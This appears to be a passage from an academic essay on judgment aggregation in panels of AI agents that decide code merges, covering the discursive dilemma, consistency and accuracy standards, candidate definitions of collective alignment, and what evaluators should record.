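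Consistency does not establish alignment. To test alignment, the maintainer, or someone who knows the maintainer's standards, would need to judge each change from exactly the evidence that one agent had, without seeing the agent's answer. The agent would count as aligned on that change if its judgments matched that person's. If there were several principals, each would check the agent that acts for them.

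Researchers could test whether aligned agents can produce the paradox in practice by planting cases in which A, B and C receive the evidence described at the start. They would need ordinary changes to measure how often the paradox occurs, because they would have chosen the evidence in the planted cases to split the votes.

On ordinary changes, the researchers could learn more by collecting many judgment sets per change than by forming a single panel. Suppose 30 consistent agents judge a change, and 12 hold A's judgments, nine hold B's and nine hold C's. Of the 4,060 possible panels of three, 12 × 9 × 9 = 972, or 24%, would reach contradictory group judgments. If all 30 agents held the same judgments, none would. The study would still need many different changes, because panels drawn from the same 30 agents are not independent evidence.

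Next, the researchers would apply several rules to the same profiles. Issue-by-issue majority voting would show how often contradictions arise. Comparing the premise-based, conclusion-based, sequential and distance-based rules would show how often the choice of rule changes the decision. The comparison should also include a judge model and a consensus discussion, since people use these methods in practice. If the researchers know whether each change meets the conditions, they can also compare how often each method is right.

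The test needs at least three conditions, such as T, S and R (the change is reversible), to count merges that every agent opposes. With only two conditions, the majorities that accept each one share at least one agent, who accepts both and so supports the merge.

The same agents could also work as specialists, each ruling on one condition for the group. Because the researchers would already have each agent's private view of the whole merge, they could tell whether a bad decision went against the members' views or whether the members had missed the problem themselves. Shen and colleagues could not separate these two explanations in their experiments.

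Finally, the agents would discuss each change and answer all the questions again, in public and in private. This would show whether they had lined up in a single order or had followed the majority on each question until they contradicted themselves.

Sample size would matter most if contradictions were rare. If one panel judged each of 300 randomly chosen changes and none produced a contradiction, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. With 30 agents and three questions per change, judging all 300 changes once would take 27,000 short queries.

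## Whether a group has to be consistent

Every rule that guarantees consistency has a drawback. A panel could avoid these drawbacks by leaving T, S and ¬M in its record, so it matters what harm a contradiction would do.

### Pettit's argument from purposes

Pettit starts with groups that have a purpose, such as parties, trusts and firms. To pursue it together, the members must decide what their options are and which means will work. Like the party that voted on taxes and defence, they build up rulings that eventually bear on a new question. If the group decides that question by a fresh majority vote, it may act on judgments that cannot all be true, and those actions cannot all advance the same purpose. Members will then lose their commitment to the group, and outsiders will stop taking it seriously.

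Pettit adds that a group cannot solve the problem of inconsistency by always dropping whichever earlier ruling conflicts with a new one. Its record would be consistent at any given moment, but nobody could rely on it. Past rulings must usually constrain new ones, although the group may occasionally revise them.

Pettit's argument is about a group's general habits. He allows that a group may sometimes tolerate an inconsistency, openly or covertly, so he does not show that every contradiction is a serious failure. Part of the argument also concerns reputation, which matters more to a political party than to a little-known panel of software agents. The part that applies to the merge panel is the harm to the group's actions.

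### What a contradictory record does

A program that reads only two of the entries T, S and ¬M will find no inconsistency, but under the merge rule, any two of them imply that the third is false.

| Entries a program reads | What follows | Resulting judgment set | What the program might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T and S | M | A's | Merge the change |
| T and ¬M | ¬S | B's | Tell the developer to narrow the change |
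| S and ¬M | ¬T | C's | Order new tests |

The panel was supposed to settle the disagreement among A, B and C. Instead, the programs that use its record end up with the same disagreement, and each treats its own version as the panel's ruling.

A contradictory record can also justify any later decision. In classical logic, T and S imply M, and M implies "M or X" for any proposition X. Since the record also contains ¬M, X follows, even if X is "the agents may delete the backups". No sensible program would reason this way, but a person or agent that wants a particular result can do something similar by citing only the entries that favour it.

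Because the record is inconsistent, the maintainer also can't predict from it alone whether the change will go in. The maintainer must also know which entries each program reads, and perhaps in what order. An update to a deployment script could reverse the outcome without any agent changing its judgment.

### Whether a consistent group is an agent

Pettit also draws the more ambitious conclusion that a group that keeps its rulings consistent has judgments of its own. Many philosophers think that something has beliefs and intentions only if it manages them more or less rationally, for example by giving up a belief when evidence contradicts it. A group can meet this standard by keeping its rulings consistent, but may not if it decides everything by fresh majority votes. Pettit and List developed this view of groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011).

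The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued that talk of a group's beliefs is only an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. On his view, "the panel accepts M" would mean that all or most of the agents accept M. But under the premise-based rule, the panel accepts M even though two of the three agents reject it. When the third condition, reversibility, is added, the panel accepts M even though all three agents reject it.

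The agents' three judgment sets together still determine the panel's judgments, but the votes on M alone do not determine its ruling on M. Suppose C comes to reject S as well as T. C still rejects M, so the votes on M do not change, with A in favour and B and C against. But only A now supports S, so the panel rejects S and therefore M, which it accepted before. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of dependence "holistic".

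Holistic dependence is not enough to make something an agent, since a spreadsheet that multiplies two median estimates to calculate GDP has it too. List argues separately that social scientists cannot explain how firms and states behave without treating them as agents. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to best explain its behaviour, he argues, we have provisional grounds for thinking it has that property. He compares these with our grounds for believing in gravity.

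This argument depends on what social scientists need in practice. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes to test the theory by examining which acts social scientists attribute to groups in the literature. It uses common-law courts as its case, where a discursive dilemma is easier to observe because the judges' views are unusually visible.

Other critics question how List and Pettit relate a group to its members. The philosopher Carol Rovane agrees that groups can be agents, but denies that a group's will has to be a function of its members' individual views. Her account could fit AI agents that pool their evidence and reason to one answer without voting. She also thinks belief in group agents is in serious tension with the individualism that List and Pettit want to keep. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with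 the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups exist at all.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004) are wary of holding groups to standards designed for persons. In their example, Liza is choosing a computer. She may overlook some of her reasons or fail to act on them, but she can hope that her values, taken together, support her choice. A group in a paradoxical case cannot achieve the same integrity, because its members' reasons do not combine into one coherent view.

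Consistency matters in practice whether or not the panel is an agent. If one program merges the change while another orders new tests for it, the maintainer has a problem.

### The comparison with AI systems

List also argues that group agents can be seen as a special case of AI, with social rather than electronic hardware. Both combine inputs from different sources, revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and must be rational as a whole to function well. He leaves these technical parallels for others to investigate and concentrates on responsibility.

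One of List's examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. He thinks holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap. He expects similar gaps when autonomous AI systems cause harm even though their developers, owners and operators were all careful.

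He also points out that people make up a company but only design and operate an AI system. The impossibility theorems therefore help explain how a company's judgments can differ from those of its people, but they don't apply to the relationship between an AI system and its designers. A panel of AI agents involves both relationships, because agents make up the panel and people design and operate it. The theorems apply only to the relationship between the panel and its agents.

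Suppose the premise-based panel merges a change that all three agents opposed, and the change causes an outage. List holds people responsible for a system's actions only if they operated it, authorised its use or helped design it. The maintainer chose the decision rule that produced the merge and so bears some responsibility as a designer.

List would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first condition is too demanding, since it is technically difficult to meet and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also argues that a liability agreement can plausibly fill the gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. Either way, an investigator would need to know what the panel had decided,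 which a record of T, S and ¬M would not settle.

### When inconsistency is reasonable

A careful person can have good reasons for beliefs that cannot all be true. Easwaran's *Dr. Truthlove* (2015) describes the preface paradox, in which an author has researched a book thoroughly and believes every claim in it. She also knows that every earlier book on the subject contained mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Her beliefs are inconsistent, because if every claim in the book is true, the preface is false. Fitelson's *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)* discusses both this paradox and the lottery paradox, which has the same structure. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, even though one of them will win.

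A merge panel could end up in the author's position. Suppose it has certified 500 changes, each with a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one certification is wrong is 99.3%. If the panel adds to its record that at least one certification is wrong, the record becomes inconsistent, although every entry is very probably true. Deleting that entry would make the record consistent but less informative and less honest.

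According to Fitelson, some philosophers respond to these paradoxes by insisting on consistency, which leads them to implausible claims about what evidence supports. Others conclude that there are no coherence requirements on beliefs. He prefers to look for a requirement weaker than consistency.

One candidate depends on how easy the inconsistency is to find. List (2006) proposes "consistency of degree k", which rules out only the more blatant contradictions. A set of propositions has it if every subset of k or fewer propositions is consistent. The record of 500 certifications and a warning is consistent to degree 500, because the contradiction requires all 501 entries. The set {T, S, ¬M} is consistent only to degree 2. Majority voting by consistent agents always achieves degree 2, and the higher thresholds discussed earlier guarantee higher degrees.

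### A standard based on accuracy

A different proposal comes from Briggs, Cariani and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Coherence and Group Coherence*. It judges a set of beliefs by how close it is to the truth. Fitelson, who worked on it with them, gives an exact definition. Let e(J, w) be the number of judgments in J that would be false in a possible case w. A complete judgment set J meets the standard if there is no rival J′ such that

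e(J′, w) ≤ e(J, w) in every possible case w, and
e(J′, w) < e(J, w) in at least one.

If such a rival existed, anyone who cared about accuracy could see, without knowing the facts, that switching to it could do no harm and might help.

Every consistent and complete set meets the standard, because in some possible case it contains no errors and every rival contains at least one. Some inconsistent sets meet it too. Fitelson shows that a set meets the standard if some assignment of probabilities makes each of its judgments more likely true than false. Any rival then has a higher expected number of errors, so it can't be at least as accurate in every case. The panel's record of 500 certifications and a warning therefore meets the standard.

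So do the majority judgments of any odd number of agents whose own judgment sets are consistent and complete. The proof has three steps:

1. On each question, more agents agree with the majority's answer than with the opposite one. Changing any of the majority's answers therefore increases the total number of disagreements with the agents. It follows that the majority set J has a smaller total distance from the agents' sets than any rival J′. (The distance-based rule uses the same measure but considers only consistent sets.)
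2. Each agent's judgment set is consistent, so there is a possible case in which that agent is right about everything. In that case, the number of errors in any other set is its distance from the agent's set.
3. If J′ were at least as accurate as J in every possible case, it would be at least as accurate in each of these. Its total distance from the agents' sets would then be no greater than J's, which contradicts the first step.

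The table shows how many errors each set would contain in the merge example.

| Judgment set | T and S both hold | Only T holds | Only S holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: {T, S, ¬M} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A: {T, S, M} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B: {T, ¬S, ¬M} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C: {¬T, S, ¬M} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| {¬T, ¬S, ¬M} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {T, ¬S, M} | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The majority set is never entirely right, but no other set is at least as accurate in all four cases. The set in the last row fails the standard because it is never more accurate than the majority set and is less accurate when only S holds. Of the four inconsistent sets on this agenda, only {T, S, ¬M} meets the standard.

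The proof still works if some questions matter more than others. For example, if an error about M counts as much as three errors about T, the majority's answer to each question still has the smaller weighted number of disagreements.

The proof requires the agents to be consistent, however. Briggs and colleagues prove that more complex versions of the paradox can arise even under their weaker standard. Suppose agents know that exactly two of five files contain a fault. One agent blames files 1, 2 and 3, another blames 1, 2 and 4, and a third blames 3, 4 and 5. Each agent is inconsistent because it blames three files, but each meets the weaker standard because three files can each have a 60% chance of being faulty. The majority blames files 1, 2, 3 and 4. Blaming none would be better because it would always produce two errors, whereas the majority's answer produces two if both faults are in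 the first four files and four if one of them is in file 5. So if a designer holds the agents as well as the panel only to the weaker standard, the majority's judgments may fail to meet it.

### Which standard a panel needs

A set can meet the accuracy standard without being the best one to adopt. In the earlier model, each agent judges each condition correctly with probability r. Given the votes of A, B and C, each condition then holds with probability r, and merging is right with probability r². At r = 60%, the contradictory set {T, S, ¬M} has 1.16 expected errors. The best consistent sets, B's and C's, each have 1.36, so requiring consistency reduces accuracy. At r = 80%, A's consistent set has 0.76 expected errors and the contradictory set has 1.04, so the more accurate set is also consistent.

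The accuracy standard may be enough for a panel that only reports opinions. If one reader wants to know about the tests and another about the scope, the most probable answer to each question serves them best, even if the answers conflict. List disagrees in *Collective Wisdom*, arguing that nobody would call an expert panel wise if it could not deliver minimally coherent judgments, and that accuracy on some questions cannot make up for certain failures of coherence. His objection is strongest when the panel presents its answers as one position. The panel could instead report that two of its three agents accept T, two accept S and two reject M, which are all true statements and consistent with one another.

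A low error count is not enough for a panel that must act on T, S and M together. Counting errors treats each answer separately, but a program that reads T and S will combine them and merge the change. At r = 60%, that merge is wrong 64% of the time, even though each of the two entries is more likely true than false.

Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, offer a related reason for treating the two kinds of panel differently. Separate people can get bad results when their beliefs do not fit together, but this does not generally make it irrational for them to disagree. They need to be coherent when they share a value and can coordinate their actions. Agents that serve one maintainer and control one codebase meet both conditions. Agents that serve different principals may share only some values, but they still have to coordinate if they can make only one decision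 about the merge.

How much consistency a panel needs also depends on how many entries a decision uses. If no decision uses more than k entries, consistency of degree k ensures that no decision rests on a contradiction. The merge decision uses three entries, so majority voting, which guarantees only degree 2, can leave it resting on a contradiction. The warning about the 500 certifications does no harm as long as no decision depends on all 501 entries. The maintainer can use the warning to plan audits and still rely on each certification.

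This protection fails if programs add their own conclusions to the record. Suppose a program reads T and S and writes down M. The record now contains both M and ¬M, so a program can find a contradiction by reading two entries instead of three. A panel that keeps an inconsistent record for its accuracy must therefore store it separately from the rulings that other programs act on, and those rulings must be consistent.

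## How collective alignment could be defined

A panel can be consistent without being aligned. A panel that always rejected T, S and M, whatever its agents thought, would be consistent but would never merge a good change. An aligned agent judges as its principal would on the same evidence, but there is no agreed equivalent of this condition for a panel.

The table shows how six candidate definitions apply to two profiles, assuming that A, B and C are all aligned. The first is the original profile. The second is the three-condition profile, in which all three agents oppose the merge although a majority accepts each of T, S and R. The first profile has eight possible complete judgment sets and the second has 16, and half are consistent in each case.

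| The panel is aligned if… | Sets that qualify, original profile | Sets that qualify, three conditions |
|---|---|---|
| every member is aligned | All eight, including the contradictory {T, S, ¬M} | All 16, including the contradictory {T, S, R, ¬M} |
| it agrees with the majority on every question | Only {T, S, ¬M} | Only {T, S, R, ¬M} |
| some member holds its judgment set | A's (merge), B's and C's (refuse) | A's, B's and C's (all refuse, for different reasons) |
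| it never overrides a unanimous judgment | All eight, because no judgment is unanimous | The eight that include ¬M, one of them contradictory |
| it decides as the principal would, given all the members' evidence | One set, which depends on the evidence | One set, which depends on the evidence and on how sure the principal wants to be |
| it follows a procedure that the principals approved in advance | Whatever the approved rule yields | Whatever the approved rule yields, which may be a merge that every agent opposes |

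### Aligned members

If a panel is defined as aligned whenever all its members are, no decision it makes can show that it is misaligned. The panel would count as aligned even if it produced the contradictory record {T, S, ¬M}, finding a change well tested and in scope but not merging it. It would also count as aligned if it produced {¬T, ¬S, M}, merging a change it had just found badly tested and out of scope.

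A panel can also decide well without every member being aligned. For example, two careful agents can outvote a third that accepts every change without reading it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends aligning every agent individually and using market incentives to limit collective misalignment. This is sensible where a single bad agent can do damage, but it doesn't define a good collective decision.

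Faithful agents can also serve their principals badly because of how they interact. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) describe two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car alone on it and 3 to each car if both take it. The beach road is worth 2 to a car alone on it. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large even when each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays as well as it can.

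Their own measure of collective alignment depends on how similar the players' preferences are and is perfect only when they are identical. It would not detect the problem in the merge panel. If A, B and C all want exactly what the maintainer wants, their preferences are identical, but they still disagree about the tests and the scope, which are questions of judgment.

### Agreement with the members

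No consistent set agrees with the majority on every question in either profile. A designer could instead ask for as much agreement as consistency allows, as the distance-based rule does. This standard leaves A's, B's and C's sets tied on both profiles.

The definition could require the panel to adopt a set of judgments that one of its members holds. Such a set is always consistent and includes every judgment that all the members share. But on the original profile, this allows the panel either to merge or to refuse, and choosing a member's set by lot would satisfy the definition.

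There is a serious case for choosing at random in some settings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. When majority preferences among the responses form a cycle, a "maximal lottery" picks a response at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other lottery would beat it in majority comparisons on average. If three responses are evenly matched, each has a one-third chance. This could suit a chatbot that answers similar questions thousands of times, since the mixture of answers reflects the disagreement. The maintainer would not get this benefit, because a single codebase will either contain the change or not.

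Requiring the group to adopt one member's full set of judgments can also exclude the most probable answer. In the three-condition profile, no agent holds {T, S, R, M}. But if the agents are right 90% of the time and their evidence is independent, the probability that merging is right is 73%, as calculated earlier.

Respect for unanimity is a weaker requirement. On the original profile, it allows any outcome, even a contradictory one. With three conditions, it excludes the premise-based rule, which leads to a merge that all three agents oppose.

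Halpern and colleagues treat unanimity as a minimum standard, since a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible consensus. They also report that common training methods can violate it. These methods use people's choices to fit a "reward model", which gives each response a score. If the model could score each response separately, the standard method would satisfy unanimity. In practice, one limited set of parameters produces every score, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of reward models, everyone can prefer one response to another while the fitted model gives the other a higher score, because that fits the remaining comparisons better.

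Such a reversal is an accident of fitting a curve and has no justification. The premise-based merge also overrides a unanimous judgment, but a majority supports each step towards its result. A definition that simply forbids overriding unanimous judgments treats the two cases alike.

### The principal's judgment on all the evidence

The definition of an aligned agent can also apply to the panel itself, if we count all the members' evidence as the panel's. In the original story, a maintainer who saw everything the agents had seen would accept S because of the message that widened the work order. The maintainer would probably reject T, since one clean report does not outweigh the test that C saw fail at random. The panel should then adopt C's judgments, {¬T, S, ¬M}.

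Now suppose A had also seen a log that traced the random failures to a faulty server, which someone has since replaced. A still accepts T, and C, which hasn't seen the log, still rejects it. The votes are the same, but the maintainer would now accept T and merge. No rule that uses only the votes can give the right answer in both cases.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Suppose the maintainer tolerates one unreliable test but not two. A has seen one test fail at random, B has seen a different test fail at random, and C has seen neither failure. Each agent accepts T, as the maintainer would on the same evidence. But the maintainer would reject T given all the evidence, so a panel that adopts its members' unanimous judgment gets T wrong, even though the votes involve no paradox.

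For a panel with one principal, this definition comes closest to the panel's purpose. It gives a single answer if there is a fact about what the principal would decide, but sometimes there may not be one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes AI that follows a person's instructions from AI that follows their intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can lead to different merge decisions. The maintainer's instruction is to merge if T and S hold, but a change that meets both conditions might remove a feature the maintainer forgot to protect.

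Written principles also leave gaps, since general principles seldom settle how to apply them to a concrete case, as Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*. He cites findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither response in a substantial share of the human-labelled data used to train models. The word "adequate" in the definition of T will raise the same difficulty whenever a test suite is good but incomplete.

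Evaluators should fill such gaps before they know the outcome. Großmann (2026) warns in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that if nobody specifies the relevant intention beforehand, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. A maintainer assessing the panel should therefore judge the pooled evidence before learning whether the change caused an outage.

When there are several principals, the definition can give several answers. If three teams apply different standards to the same evidence, their judgments may match those of A, B and C. Combining the teams' judgments then requires a rule, and the impossibility theorems apply to the teams as they did to the agents.

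*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal et al., 2025) tries to cover such cases with a broader definition, "holistic alignment". An agent meets it if its objectives fit those of the other agents for the task at hand, without compromising the balance and plurality of users' preferences and values, and while ensuring humanity's well-being. In the paper's example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company deliver aid after an earthquake. If no plan satisfies everyone, the paper suggests using agreed metrics to choose among the Pareto-optimal plans, those in which no party could do better without another doing worse. But if A's team wants the merge and the other two do not, merging and refusing are both Pareto-optimal, so the choice depends entirely on the metric, which the definition does not supply.

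### A procedure approved in advance

Teams that disagree about a merge may still agree on how to decide it. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and the philosopher Geoff Keeling present the best-known position of this kind, that AI should follow principles that result from a fair process. They think that asking AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when many parties are involved and fails to justify the system to the people it affects, who may disagree about what is valuable.

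This requires more than the principals' approval. Two teams might approve a bad rule because the third would otherwise block the project, and nobody may have asked the people who use the software.

If collective alignment requires only that the teams approved the aggregation rule, very different outcomes can count as aligned. On the original profile, merging is aligned if the teams approved the premise-based rule, and refusing to merge is aligned if they approved the conclusion-based rule. Even the contradictory record is aligned if they chose issue-by-issue majority voting without noticing that it can produce contradictions.

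With three conditions, the premise-based rule merges a change that every agent opposes. If the agents are faithful and the teams have nothing more to learn from one another, every team opposes it too. The teams might accept an occasional result like this in return for a predictable rule. They could also add a clause that sends any unanimously opposed merge back to them, though they would then have to settle the hardest cases without the procedure.

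Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views cannot replace moral reasoning but "merely relocates it". Somebody must still decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh each person's input, and which procedure to use. For the merge panel, this means deciding whether users have a say, whether the teams vote on T or on its separate grounds, and which rule combines the votes. Any of these choices can reverse the decision. Aggregation may also be hard to see, because if developers trained A, B and C on pooled human preferences, each agent already reflects one set of answers to such questions before the panel votes.

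Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions openly, so that others can challenge and revise them. They do not conclude that groups should stop combining judgments, but they doubt that every question should be put to a vote. They revive a condition from the economist Amartya Sen that gives individuals the final say on some matters. For example, the team that owns a file might decide alone whether a change to it is in scope. The drawback, as with relying on specialists, is that a change can go in even though every team would refuse it.

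Großmann agrees that a fair process is a more plausible target than a single correct set of values, but objects that this only moves the problem to defining "fair". That is true, but the new problem may be easier, because the teams can choose a rule before they know which changes will divide them, and so before any of them can tell which team it will favour.

Anyone defining collective alignment also has to decide who chooses the principles. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that either experts or the affected public could write the principles for an AI system, whichever technique developers use to train it. An operator therefore cannot show that a panel's rules are legitimate by describing how its agents were trained.

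An approved procedure may also leave more discretion than it seems to. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) proposes ways to measure the discretion people have when the principles they use to label training data conflict. It warns of "alignment-washing", where the process gives a false sense of ethical compliance. A charter that requires "a majority decision" on each merge would leave the panel similar discretion, because majority votes on T and S can lead to one result and a majority vote on M to the other.

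### Whether alignment carries over from parts to wholes

Großmann makes the broadest case that aligning individual models does not ensure that a group of them is aligned. He argues that if individual alignment is supposed to justify deploying models, it must hold when they interact with other aligned models. If the group needs a separate standard, the guarantee for individual models does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group deals with people and institutions, so alignment has to be established again at every level.

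His evidence includes experiments by Shen and colleagues on organisations of agents and by De Marzo and colleagues on conformity. He concedes that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The merge panel provides such a case, since its members are aligned by assumption and majority voting still gives a contradiction. The example of the two unreliable tests provides another. Because both cases are constructed, they prove that alignment can fail to carry over from the agents to the group, but don't show how often it does.

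Computer scientists have reached similar conclusions about safety. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are provably safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which a forbidden capability, f, requires two others, u₁ and u₂. An agent with only one of these cannot reach f, but an agent with u₁ and an agent with u₂ can reach it together. This could not happen if every capability had just one prerequisite, because any capability the two agents could reach together would already be within reach of one of them alone.

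This matches the condition under which majority voting can produce a contradiction. The propositions "u₁ is available", "u₂ is available" and "f is out of reach" cannot all be true together, although any two of them can, and the same holds for T, S and ¬M. Spera found joint prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks, taken from public benchmarks, where AI systems used several tools. This suggests that such prerequisites are common, though most will not lead to anything forbidden.

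The best reply to Großmann is that a guarantee can fail in general and still hold for a given system. Whether a property carries over from the members to the group depends on the rule and the agenda as well as the members. If an odd number of consistent agents use the premise-based rule on the original agenda, the panel's judgments are always consistent and complete, and they never override a unanimous judgment. The panel cannot merge a change that every agent opposes, because the majorities accepting the two conditions would share at least one agent, who would then favour merging. If every agent favours merging, every agent accepts both conditions, so both pass.

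Adding R breaks this guarantee, as the three-condition profile shows. The maintainer could restore it by raising the threshold for each condition, as described earlier. In a panel of five, four agents would have to accept each condition, but the panel would then refuse some good changes that simple majorities would have let through.

Spera offers a comparable check for capabilities. Given a full list of the capabilities and the links between them, a computer can quickly work out everything that a particular group of agents could reach. Such a list is hard to complete when agents write and run their own programs. Franco and Gershenson prove that no general procedure can determine whether such an agent will ever run a dangerous program. A procedure exists if the agent's memory and running time are limited, but in the worst case it may take too long to be useful.

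Großmann himself accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, but it is still disputed how many useful systems are that narrow. A merge panel with a fixed checklist qualifies, while a team of agents that runs a project for months does not, because it keeps taking on questions linked to its old ones. The team's guarantee no longer holds once it takes on a question outside the agenda covered by the proof.

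Some researchers are therefore studying the rules themselves. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) asks whether well-chosen "constitutions" can keep an evolving population of agents aligned. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that collective alignment depends on the institutions that govern agents' interactions as well as on the models, and that these institutions trade off competing objectives. The impossibility theorems give exact examples of such trade-offs.

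### What an evaluator would have to record

An evaluator who tests each agent separately learns nothing about the rule that combines their judgments. Logging the votes on the merge is not enough either, because agents can cast the same votes on M while judging the conditions differently, as in the earlier case where C comes to reject S. The decision depends on the rule for only some of these sets of judgments.

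The next table lists what the evaluator would need, with sample entries for the merge panel.

| Record | Sample entry | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's judgments on the reasons and the decision, before any discussion | A: T, S, M. B: T, ¬S, ¬M. C: ¬T, S, ¬M. | Whether the majorities conflict, and whether the panel overrode a unanimous judgment |
| The evidence each agent had | C watched a test pass and fail at random | What the principal would decide given all the evidence |
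| The rule, who approved it, and when | Premise-based; the maintainer approved it before the vote | Whether the panel followed an approved procedure |
| The order of the questions and of the speakers | T, then S; A spoke first | Whether another order would have changed the result |
| The outcome under other reasonable rules | Conclusion-based: refuse | How far the decision depended on the choice of rule |

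The order in which the agents speak matters as well as the order of the questions. Großmann cites work by Bajaj and colleagues where changing the order of interaction substantially altered the agents' collective decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same. The evaluator could rerun a sample of cases with the agents in a different order to see how often the decision changes.

Comparing rules needs no new runs if the log contains every agent's judgments, but the evaluator should name the alternative rules in advance. On the original profile, each of the four consistent sets has some rule that supports it, so anyone who can choose the comparison afterwards can make the decision look either fragile or secure. It also helps to separate cases where the decision changes from those where only the reasons do, because "T then M" and "S then M" both lead to a refusal but result in opposite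 advice for the developer.

An average disagreement rate can hide which changes are most affected by the choice of rule. Suppose three agents each judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently, and each condition holds for half of all changes, also independently. The premise-based and conclusion-based rules then disagree on 1.2% of all changes, but on 3.9% of those that deserve merging and 0.05% of those that fail both conditions. The evaluator should therefore report the rate separately for good and bad changes wherever they can be told apart.

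The rate also depends on which changes the panel sees. Razeghi argues that an audit of a fixed set of responses can miss failures in the responses a model produces in use. Similarly, a panel tested on last year's changes may behave differently when other agents write the changes and learn which ones it approves.

Someone may also look for the rare cases deliberately. Franco and Gershenson discuss a relaxed safety standard that requires dangerous behaviour to be improbable given the inputs people are likely to send, and they note that it is useless against a malicious user. In the example above, a person who submitted 50 independent changes would have about a 46% chance of finding at least one on which the two rules disagree. An evaluator who expects such attempts should search for these cases as well as sampling ordinary ones.

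None of these entries shows whether the panel decided as its principal would have. To find out, the maintainer has to read all the evidence on a sample of changes and judge T, S and M before seeing the panel's answer. This is slow, so the sample should lean towards cases in which the rules disagree. It should also include some unanimous decisions, because the agents can all agree and still miss what their combined evidence shows, as with the two unreliable tests.
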